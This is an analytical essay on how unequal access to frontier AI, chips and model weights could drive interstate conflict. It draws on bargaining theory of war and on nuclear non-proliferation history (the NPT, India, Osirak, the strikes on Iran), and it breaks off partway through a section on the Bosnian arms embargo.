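# Unequal Access to Powerful AI and Its Effects on Conflict and Escalation

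## What unequal access is and how it can lead to conflict

Access to a capability is unequal when some groups can use it and others cannot, or can use only a weaker form. Suppose two rival states run their banks, hospitals and power grids on the same commercial software, and a company builds an AI model that finds flaws in such software faster than human experts can. The company licenses the model to one state and refuses the other. The licensed state can now find and repair flaws in its own systems. Because its rival uses the same software, each flaw it finds is also a way into the rival's systems until the rival repairs it. The excluded state is now easier to attack, even though it has lost none of its own capabilities, and it cannot tell from outside whether the licensed state is repairing its own systems or preparing to break into someone else's.

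The excluded state may do nothing, build its own model, steal one, cut off trade, or attack while it still can. States, companies and treaties have created unequal access to nuclear technology and arms supplies, and they now do the same with AI chips and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). A related term, discrimination in access, means treating groups differently when granting access, whether or not the difference is justified. For example, a company discriminates in this sense when it refuses to give a criminal gang access to a hacking model.

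### What the restriction covers, and who sets it

Restrictions on AI apply to chips, model weights, or the use of a model through a service. Chips are the specialised processors on which developers train and run models. They are physical goods made in few factories, so a government can stop them at a border. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a large share of advanced chips come from Taiwan. Restricting chips works slowly because buyers keep the ones they already own. Weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and nobody can recall a copy. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the file. When a provider offers a model as a service, it keeps the weights on its own machines and answers requests over a network, so it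 can withdraw access overnight.

It is uncertain how well a provider can enforce that limit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes a range from tight control by one or a few organisations to models so widespread that nobody can restrict or observe their use. Between these extremes, a provider can turn clients away, refuse particular requests and keep logs, but there may be too many users for these measures to work, and a rejected user may find a laxer provider in another country.

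A company, a state or a treaty may determine who gets access. A company uses its own judgement and acts through contracts, and it can change its decision within a day. A state acts through law, such as export controls, which require a licence to transfer goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. A treaty binds the states that join it to shared written rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows five members to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest from having them.

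Outsiders have more trouble than insiders telling whether a company or its government decided who gets access. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that foreign governments may see close links between American AI companies and their government even where the links are weak. It cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated DeepMind's ability, as shown by its Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If a company refuses a foreign customer, the customer's government may therefore see the refusal as a hostile act by the company's government.

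### Five routes to conflict

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, from trade measures up to armed attack. Unequal access can cause it in at least five ways.

The gravest risk is a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. (A pre-emptive attack answers an attack thought to be imminent.) *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), an article that much later work on the causes of war builds on, argues that a declining state need not fear invasion to have this motive. It may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but if it had dominated Gulf oil, it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common than pre-emptive ones,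 and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every great-power war between 1848 and 1918 started as a preventive war.

In the case of AI, the fear is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get what it wants across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make this possible, but argue that a rival's belief in it could be enough to raise the risk of attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, draws a similar conclusion from Burdette and Demelash (2025), *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues say the attack may never come, because officials may dismiss AI far beyond human ability as science fiction, a strike might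 fail to destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war over a feared shift in power.

A less drastic response is to arm. In a security dilemma, measures that one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe and prompt it to respond. The flaw-finding model fits this pattern closely, because the same discovery lets a defender write a patch and an attacker write an intrusion tool. The underlying theory, which Lohn traces to the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that both sides have more reason to strike when technology helps attack more than defence, and less when it helps defence more. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is also harder to count than planes and missiles. A state that cannot count its rival's strength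 has reason to prepare for a high estimate.

The textbook spiral does not fully explain how a build-up turns into a war. Fearon complains that in the usual account, suspicion and weapons "somehow" end in attack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, offers one possible missing step, which is that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival indefinitely costs more than the expected cost of one war to remove the threat.

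Selective arming, or giving one party to a conflict a capability that its opponent lacks, may also lead that party to demand more and concede less. In Fearon's model, a stronger state demands the most that its opponent would accept rather than fight. This avoids war as long as the state knows its opponent's limit. When it has to guess, a larger demand brings a larger gain if the opponent gives way, but also a larger risk of war. Russia misjudged Japan's limit in 1903, when its leaders refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan attacked in 1904. Nobody had selectively armed Russia, so the episode is evidence about overconfidence and applies to selective arming only by analogy.

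The excluded side can retaliate outside the field in which it is weak, by withholding raw materials, closing its market, backing a third party's forces or hacking. Lohn notes that low entry costs may let a small, less advanced country threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. He also reports a more hopeful idea from Jervis and Jason Healey, that cyber operations act as a "pressure release valve" by letting states pursue disputes without armed force. If they are right, retaliation by hacking would increase hostile acts but make war less likely.

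The last of the five causes is grievance, which arises when a restriction lacks legitimacy. A rule is legitimate when those subject to it believe that its maker has the right to make it and applies it fairly. A government that finds a restriction reasonable may accept it. One that sees favouritism has less reason to admit inspectors or sign the next agreement, and more reason to circumvent the restriction by smuggling, renting, copying or building the denied capability. This need not lead to fighting, but it weakens the rule and makes those who still comply begin to look foolish. Grievance is the hardest of the five causes to prove, because a state that badly wants a capability would probably look for a way round the rule even if it thought the rule fair.

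### When imbalance keeps the peace

Unequal access can also make war less likely, so equal access is not necessarily safer. A state that is certain to lose a war has good reason not to start one, and its stronger neighbour can often get what it wants without fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that states are very unlikely to go to war when they agree about their relative power, and agreement is presumably easier when one state is much stronger than the other.

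Fearon rejects Blainey's claim as a general rule, because two states may fight precisely because they agree about how power is shifting. His objection applies only when the balance of power is changing. Powell calls a state dissatisfied when it expects to get more by fighting than it already has. By this definition, a country that has been weak for fifty years and receives a weak country's share is satisfied, even if that share is unjust. On this view, a monopoly on a strong AI model would be most dangerous while it was forming. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes a case that faster development could help stability by bringing clarity sooner.

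Wide access has its own dangers because it increases the number of parties that can attack. Besides states, Lohn lists criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and disgruntled insiders as attackers. If AI with the skill of a human expert spread to all of them, many more groups could carry out intrusions that now require a state's hacking unit. A small water company could also have an expert defender that it cannot afford today, and Lohn does not say which effect will be larger. In the opening example, giving the excluded state a licence too would ease the two rivals' fear of each other, while releasing the weights to everyone would expose both to attacks by third parties.

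### The commitment problem in numbers

War destroys part of what the two sides fight over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting would. Fearon offers two main explanations for why states still fail to agree on one. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, along with reasons to lie about it. The second is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the terms later. Powell traces several versions of the commitment problem to a large and rapid shift in power.

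Suppose two states divide a prize that yields 1 a year forever. Each values a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain now (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. War can happen only once. Each side loses 0.5 by fighting, and the winner takes the whole stream. A state that wins with probability p therefore values war at 10p − 0.5. At even odds, war is worth 4.5 to each state, or 9 in total, while peace gives them 10 to share. Both states are better off with any lasting division that gives each more than 4.5.

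If one state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 next year and stays there, war will then be worth only 10 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to it, and the rising state, which makes the offers, will offer exactly that much. Even if the rising state gives up the entire prize this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 to the declining state, while war now is worth 4.5, so the declining state fights. A believable promise of 0.45 a year forever would have prevented the war and left the rising state with 5.5, more than the 4.5 it expects from war. But both sides know that the rising state would have no reason to keep that promise next year.

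If the declining state's odds of winning a war fall to the same 0.2 in steps of 0.05 a year, peace holds. Each year, the rising state has to compensate the declining state for the difference between what war is worth to it now and what war will be worth to it next year, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9.

| Year | Declining state's odds | War now | War next year × 0.9 | Share of this year's prize that keeps the peace |
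|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 3.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4.0 | 3.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 2.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 onwards | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

No share in the last column exceeds 1, so the rising state can concede every one. If the declining state starts with even odds, the largest single fall f in its odds that the rising state can compensate solves 1 + 0.9 × (10 × (0.5 − f) − 0.5) = 4.5, which gives f ≈ 0.06. Fearon's general condition, under which attack is rational when δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², gives the same limit. Here δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's odds before and after the shift, and C is the declining state's cost of war. If the declining state starts out ahead, with odds of 0.8, the limit falls to about 0.03, so a dominant power that is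 losing its lead is harder to compensate than an equal.

In practice, 0.06 is probably generous. Keeping the peace in year 1 means giving nine-tenths of the prize to a rival that is about to weaken, and a government would probably struggle to defend that at home.

### What the assumptions do

The calculation assumes that the rising side makes the offers, that everyone knows the odds, and that the states are risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble by its average result. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

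If the declining state could claim everything that the two states save by not fighting next year, the largest fall in its power that could occur without causing war would rise from about 0.06 to about 0.16. This limit comes from Powell's broader condition, under which war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, the total that the two sides save by not fighting (here 1). A fall of 0.3 is too large under either rule.

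Uncertainty about the odds can make war more or less likely. If each state believes that it would win with probability 0.6, each values war at 5.5. Together they would need 11 to accept peace, but the prize is worth only 10. Something like this happened in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain of victory and the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Uncertainty about the future shift, however, helps peace. If the declining state thinks that the fall to 0.2 has one chance in five and that otherwise nothing will change, the expected fall is only 0.06, and the rising state can compensate it. Patell and Guest make this point about AI, arguing that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use one to destroy other states, and that each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival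 needs.

A state that dislikes risk behaves much as if war would do it more damage. This only partly discourages war now, because a war next year would also do more damage, which lets the stronger side demand more. In the example, the damage to the declining state has to rise from 0.5 to 4, equal to four years of the whole prize, before it accepts the fall to 0.2 without fighting. Damage on that scale is plausible between nuclear powers, but only while the weaker side can still retaliate. Fearon, whose later work Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent.

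In the model, both states' motives are also known and fixed. The problem gets worse when Patell and Guest drop this assumption. A pledge from today's leaders may not bind their successors, or even the same people after some years of dominance, and a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer. They therefore look beyond promises to what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that make it difficult or impossible for a state to destroy its rivals. Fearon sees an older remedy in the European powers' practice of "compensation". A rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength if that spares it an attack. Likewise, the rising state in the example would choose the slow climb over the sudden one because it would keep 5.5 instead of 4.5.

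Two variations are especially relevant to AI. In the first, striking first improves a state's chances, so a state that keeps negotiating leaves that advantage to its opponent. With the costs used above, no division is safe once a state's probability of winning is more than 0.1 higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused wars, even in 1914, and thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle. In the second, the disputed object is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967 or, arguably, access to a frontier model. A state that concedes such an object is weaker in the next round of bargaining. Powell shows that peace survives if small concessions shift the balance of power only slightly, but may fail if a single concession shifts it sharply. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, fighting between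 patient states becomes certain only when a concession shifts the probability of winning by about 0.11.

None of these figures predicts a war. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A large, fast, well-understood shift in power can happen without a war, and a war that follows one may have had another cause.

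### Five questions for every case

Cases as far apart as a nuclear treaty and a software licence become comparable when the same questions go to each.

1. **Who chooses?** A company, a state and a treaty differ in how fast they can reverse a decision and in how far the excluded can believe their promises.
2. **By what criterion?** A test that an outsider could one day pass gives it a reason to wait. A list of friends does not, and neither does a cut-off date in the past.
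3. **What do the excluded receive?** They may get a weaker version, later access, protection, money or nothing. In the bargaining model this is the payment that decides between peace and attack.
4. **How do they respond?** The five routes give the possibilities to look for, and acceptance is a sixth.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** The rivals may have been enemies already, the excluded state may have planned its own programme before anyone refused it anything, and a quiet period may owe more to the cost of war than to the fairness of the rule.

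## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: one rule for five states, another for the rest

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most widely joined agreement in which states have consented to unequal access. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), Britain, France and, last, China in October 1964. India first tested a device in 1974, after the cutoff, so it can join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Any of the five can block an amendment to admit another nuclear-weapon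 state, because Article VIII requires all of them to vote for any amendment.

### What each class owes the other

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | Every other member |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to acquire them | Must not make, acquire or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Must attach inspection to the nuclear material and specialised equipment they supply to non-nuclear states | The same, and must accept inspection of all nuclear material in their own peaceful activities |
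| IV | Have a right to civilian nuclear energy, and must help others to develop it if they can | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors check the declaration by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and installing cameras.

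Most members agree to forgo nuclear weapons and open their nuclear facilities to inspection. In return, they get civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states will work towards disarmament. The obligations of the states without weapons apply immediately, and inspectors can check compliance. The disarmament promise, in Article VI, has no deadline or provision for inspection. Because the article binds every party to negotiate, each of the five can blame the others when talks stall.

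The treaty promises civilian nuclear energy to states that give up nuclear weapons, but the same technology can bring them close to a bomb. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to the few per cent of uranium-235 used in power stations can reach the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb if they run for longer. Article IV guarantees a right to nuclear energy "without discrimination" and neither mentions enrichment nor rules it out. A state can therefore come most of the way to a weapon while claiming only what the treaty promised it. Under Article X, it can then leave on three months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

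### India's objection

India refused to sign the treaty. The best-known defence of its position came from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) starts from the principle that all states' security interests are equal and legitimate. He argues that the world can therefore either abolish nuclear weapons for everyone or accept that other states may need them too. He also asks why the weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they make the five recognised nuclear states safer.

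Much of Singh's case concerns security more than status. China attacked India in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India sought a security guarantee from other powers but got none. Singh writes that China then helped Pakistan's nuclear programme and faced no penalty. Most states without nuclear weapons have the protection of an ally that has them. He lists the members of the Western alliance, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and finds only Africa and southern Asia without such protection. He calls this difference "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

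Singh also explains why India acted when it did. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. He argues that this made a temporary privilege permanent and that India could no longer keep its capability in reserve. A year later, negotiators wrote a ban on all nuclear tests that could take effect only if 44 named states, including India, joined. Singh regarded that clause as coercion.

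The usual reply is that states without nuclear weapons benefit from one another's restraint. Thomas Graham led the American effort to extend the treaty in 1995, and Graham and Shaw (1998) report that it was extended partly because of the belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Suppose each of two neighbouring states would rather neither had the bomb than both, but fears being the only one without it. Both may build one if there are no inspections. Inspections let each see that the other has not, which leaves both better off even though five distant states remain armed.

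The events of 1998 partly support this reply. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, about two weeks after India, and even Singh calls its response predictable. He would answer that Pakistan already had the bomb in secret, as its chief nuclear scientist had indicated in a 1987 interview. A more serious difficulty for the reply is that China, India's larger rival, is one of the five. A rule that could bind Pakistan but left China armed would have given India much less than Brazil gains from a rule that binds Argentina.

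The treaty's unfairness cannot have started India's nuclear programme, because by Singh's own account India was looking into an underground explosion in the mid-1960s, before the treaty existed. It may have affected the timing of the tests and the decision to test openly. In a 2016 Brookings book chapter, Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, calls the tests a manifestation of "long-festering differences". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* points to a new consensus that India needed the weapons for its security and to a public desire for international recognition. Other analysts stress elections and the ideology of the Hindu nationalist party that had just taken office. Singh denies this, arguing that a single low-yield device would have been enough to impress voters. Some Indian and other South Asian critics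 did not accept the security argument. An article in Himal Southasian argues that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China had improved.

### A waiver for India and an exit for North Korea

India's first test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear trade. From 1992 the group required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India refused because it had a weapons programme to protect. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from this rule, even though India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection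 and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

The waiver gave India much of what other states had received for renouncing the bomb. South Africa, for instance, had dismantled six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991. Supporters of the waiver could argue that India was never going to disarm, and that inspectors would now see reactors that had been closed to them. Both arguments are reasonable, but the treaty contains no such grounds for exempting one country. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. China had been supplying Pakistan long before 2008 and went on to sell it more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered the sales. No member left the treaty in protest, and any damage the waiver did to the treaty's legitimacy is hard to see in what governments did.

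North Korea used the treaty's exit clause, Article X. It joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. Article X requires a departing state to give notice and reasons, but does not require it to return technology it acquired as a member. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea still has its weapons.

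### Who attacks nuclear programmes

Some states have used force to try to keep others from getting the bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, though he stresses that such attacks are relatively rare.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines which nuclear programmes attract attacks, using every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. On the website Good Authority, the two political scientists describe some of these cases, including Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War, strikes on Iran's facilities during its war with Iraq, and Israel's surprise attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Fuhrmann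 and Kreps expected attacks where the two states had already fought, where the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and where the two had conflicting foreign policies.

The statistics supported all three expectations. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If no relationship existed, chance would produce a result at least this strong about once in 200 tries. Fox and colleagues got the same figure when they reran the original data and code in 2020, which confirms the calculation but does not test the choices made in the data and code. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers, who accepted serious consequences when they thought the threat was grave.

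The study includes strikes that states only considered, which gives it more cases but mixes plans with actual attacks, and governments do not record or release all their plans. Even so, the results suggest that attackers choose targets more by hostility than by legal status under the treaty. A state with a dangerous enemy is a likely target even if it is a treaty member under inspection, while a state without one is fairly safe even outside the treaty. This fits the commitment problem, since a former enemy has the most reason to doubt a promise of restraint. The study cannot separate the effect of unequal access from that of earlier hostility.

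### Osirak: a destroyed reactor and a secret programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and the IAEA inspected. Iraq was a member of the treaty and Israel was not. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* defines such attacks partly by the aim of delaying the target's bomb, so delay is a fair measure of their success.

The results were mixed by that measure, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a history of the Iraqi programme that draws on Iraqi sources. The strike prevented Iraq from using the reactor to develop a weapon and pushed it towards enriching uranium, which was slower and technically harder. But Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the attack, only a civilian effort that might have drifted towards one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein's government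 started a secret weapons programme with far more people and money. The programme was badly run, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and it took the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed to stop it.

The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Those who think Saddam had already decided to build a bomb will say the strike delayed it by years, whereas on Braut-Hegghammer's account it helped him decide to build one. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave it another reason to want the bomb, so Israel's attack may not explain all of the later effort. But Iraq hid the new programme from inspectors, and that secrecy is easier to attribute to the loss of a reactor that everyone could see.

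### The strikes on Iran

Iran's case has moved faster. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, gives the sequence of events. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which maintains that no state may do this while its inspection agreement is in force. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them void in November.

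A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes. President Trump has said its aim is to keep Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating in June 2025. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign in October 2026 that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild what the attackers had hit. As far as outsiders can tell, then, the attacks have delayed Iran's enrichment.

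The strikes have also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Before the first strikes, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Since then, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where it is. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began. They have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is. In the quarter before November 2026, they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran's deputy foreign minister has refused access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently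 and Iran's conditions are met.

The attacks have given Iranian opponents of the treaty a new argument. In September 2026, 130 members of parliament called for withdrawal, according to the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. They cited "structural discrimination", the loss of Article IV benefits and the use of inspections to identify targets. Unlike India, which had complained about being outside the circle of protected states, they complain that accepting inspection brought no protection. Their argument leaves out Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far beyond what a power station normally needs, and the board's finding of non-compliance. Iran denies seeking a bomb. It was still a party to the treaty in early October, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports, and parliament was still debating an exit in mid-November,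 according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### The failed conference of 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years. The conference of April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the breakdown largely to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

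Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that three review conferences in a row each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Both states are among the five that the two-class rule favors, so the failures do not necessarily show a revolt against it.

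The text that the 2026 conference nearly adopted offers better evidence of grievance. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to the United Nations, the deleted passages included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Singh, whose country had not joined the treaty, had made almost the same point 28 years earlier. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained afterwards that the five had shown too little flexibility. The final draft also lost its paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected.

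None of these six countries threatened to leave the treaty. Experts quoted in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) expect it to survive with "diminished legitimacy". Members can resent a rule for decades and still obey it, especially if their neighbours do too.

### How much of the restraint is due to the treaty

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, five of which the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea tested a bomb only after announcing its withdrawal. No member outside the five has openly tested a bomb while it accepted the treaty's obligations.

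This record is weaker evidence for the treaty than it seems, because states that wanted the bomb had a reason not to sign. If only uninterested states had joined, the record would look just as good even if the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour. But some members did want weapons, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued them while in the treaty. In 2016 Fuhrmann and another political scientist, Yonatan Lupu, tried to correct statistically for states' differing willingness to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result suggests that the treaty made a difference, though no statistical correction can fully capture what a government privately wants.

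Alliances explain much of the rest. Germany and Japan could have built the bomb but had American protection instead. South Korea started a weapons project in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure around the time it ratified the treaty, so the effects of the pressure and the treaty are hard to separate. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programmes of concern but had stopped short of weapons before either joined, so the treaty's obligations cannot explain their restraint. Most African states had neither an ally's protection nor a bomb programme. The expense and the lack of an enemy that a bomb would deter are probably enough to explain why they did not build one.

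The treaty therefore probably mattered most to a middle group of states that could have built a bomb and had some reason to want one. It made a secret programme harder to run and gave a hesitant government evidence that its neighbour was hesitating too. Without the alliances, that group would have been larger, and inspection alone probably would not have kept its members from building a bomb.

### What AI has in common with the nuclear case

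Nuclear inspection relies on the fact that removing a kilogram of uranium leaves the owner's stock a kilogram short, which inspectors can detect by weighing it. A thief can copy an AI model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The closest equivalent to uranium is the AI chip. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre to work out how much computing the owner could do, but they would learn little about its purpose. Inspectors also lose track of countable material once they have to leave, as Iran has shown.

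The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, because it aims to stop new states from getting them. If states fear what the leading AI developers will do, an AI treaty on the same pattern would send inspectors to the wrong places. They would need to inspect the most advanced laboratories instead, whose owners have the most to hide and the least need of anything others can offer. An inspector with full access to a model's weights could also copy them, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh a container of uranium without taking any home in a form that another state could use.

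Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, but the level of uranium enrichment helps distinguish one from the other. A 2015 agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and 60 per cent was clearly beyond what power reactors need. There is no comparable measure for an AI model that finds flaws in software. Being denied AI would also do more harm than being denied enrichment. A country without enrichment can buy reactor fuel or burn gas, whereas a country without strong AI might fall behind in most of its industries. Proposals to share AI's benefits therefore have to compensate for a larger loss.

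An AI treaty could cover privately owned models, just as Article III covers all peaceful nuclear activity on a member's territory, whoever owns it. The practical difficulty is greater, because governments own the nuclear weapons, whereas companies own most of the leading AI models and can sell access to them, move work abroad or release the weights before any treaty comes into force. A cut-off date would also work badly for AI. The bombs of 1967 would still deter an attack today, but a company that leads the field on a given date may be behind within a year, and a treaty that named it would then protect a privilege that no longer reflected the company's strength.

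## Arming one side of a war: Bosnia 1992–95 and Nagorno-Karabakh 2020

The arms embargo that the United Nations imposed on Yugoslavia in 1991 applied to all sides alike, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose text divides states into two classes. Yet under the embargo, one side of the Bosnian war had eight to ten times as many tanks as the other. In the South Caucasus, no binding rule restricted arms sales to either side. Azerbaijan bought far more weapons than Armenia, and in 2020 it used them to retake land it had lost in the 1990s.

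### One embargo, two unequal armies

Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics. Two of them, Slovenia and Croatia, declared independence in June 1991, and the federal army, the JNA, was soon fighting in Croatia alongside local Serbs. On 25 September, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 713 (1991), which ordered all states to apply a "general and complete embargo" on deliveries of weapons to Yugoslavia.

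An embargo on deliveries doesn't affect weapons already in the country, and the JNA held most of the heavy ones. Domovinski rat's *The world imposes an arms embargo on Croatia* (2020), a partisan Croatian account, reports that the American secretary of state, James Baker, blamed Serbia's government and the JNA at the same Council session. It fairly criticizes the Council for then punishing the republic they were attacking. Croatia partly closed the gap by besieging JNA barracks and seizing the weapons inside.

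Bosnia was in a worse position. The JNA had removed most of the weapons of Bosnia's territorial defence force before the war. Bosnia declared independence in March 1992 and joined the UN in May, but the Council had already confirmed that the embargo would cover every part of the former Yugoslavia. When the JNA formally withdrew that May, it left much of its equipment, and its soldiers from Bosnia, to a new Bosnian Serb army. *The military structure, strategy and tactics of the warring factions*, an annex to a UN expert commission's report, adds that men, arms and supplies kept crossing the Drina, the river between Serbia and Bosnia.

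Published counts of heavy weapons differ. *Vojska Republike Srpske i prikljucenija*, in the Belgrade weekly Vreme, lists the heavy weapons the Bosnian Serbs inherited from the JNA. The Los Angeles Times (1995) and *Serbs Maintain Arms Superiority*, in The Moscow Times, estimate both sides' holdings during the war.

| Source | Serb tanks | Government tanks | Serb artillery | Government artillery |
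|---|---|---|---|---|
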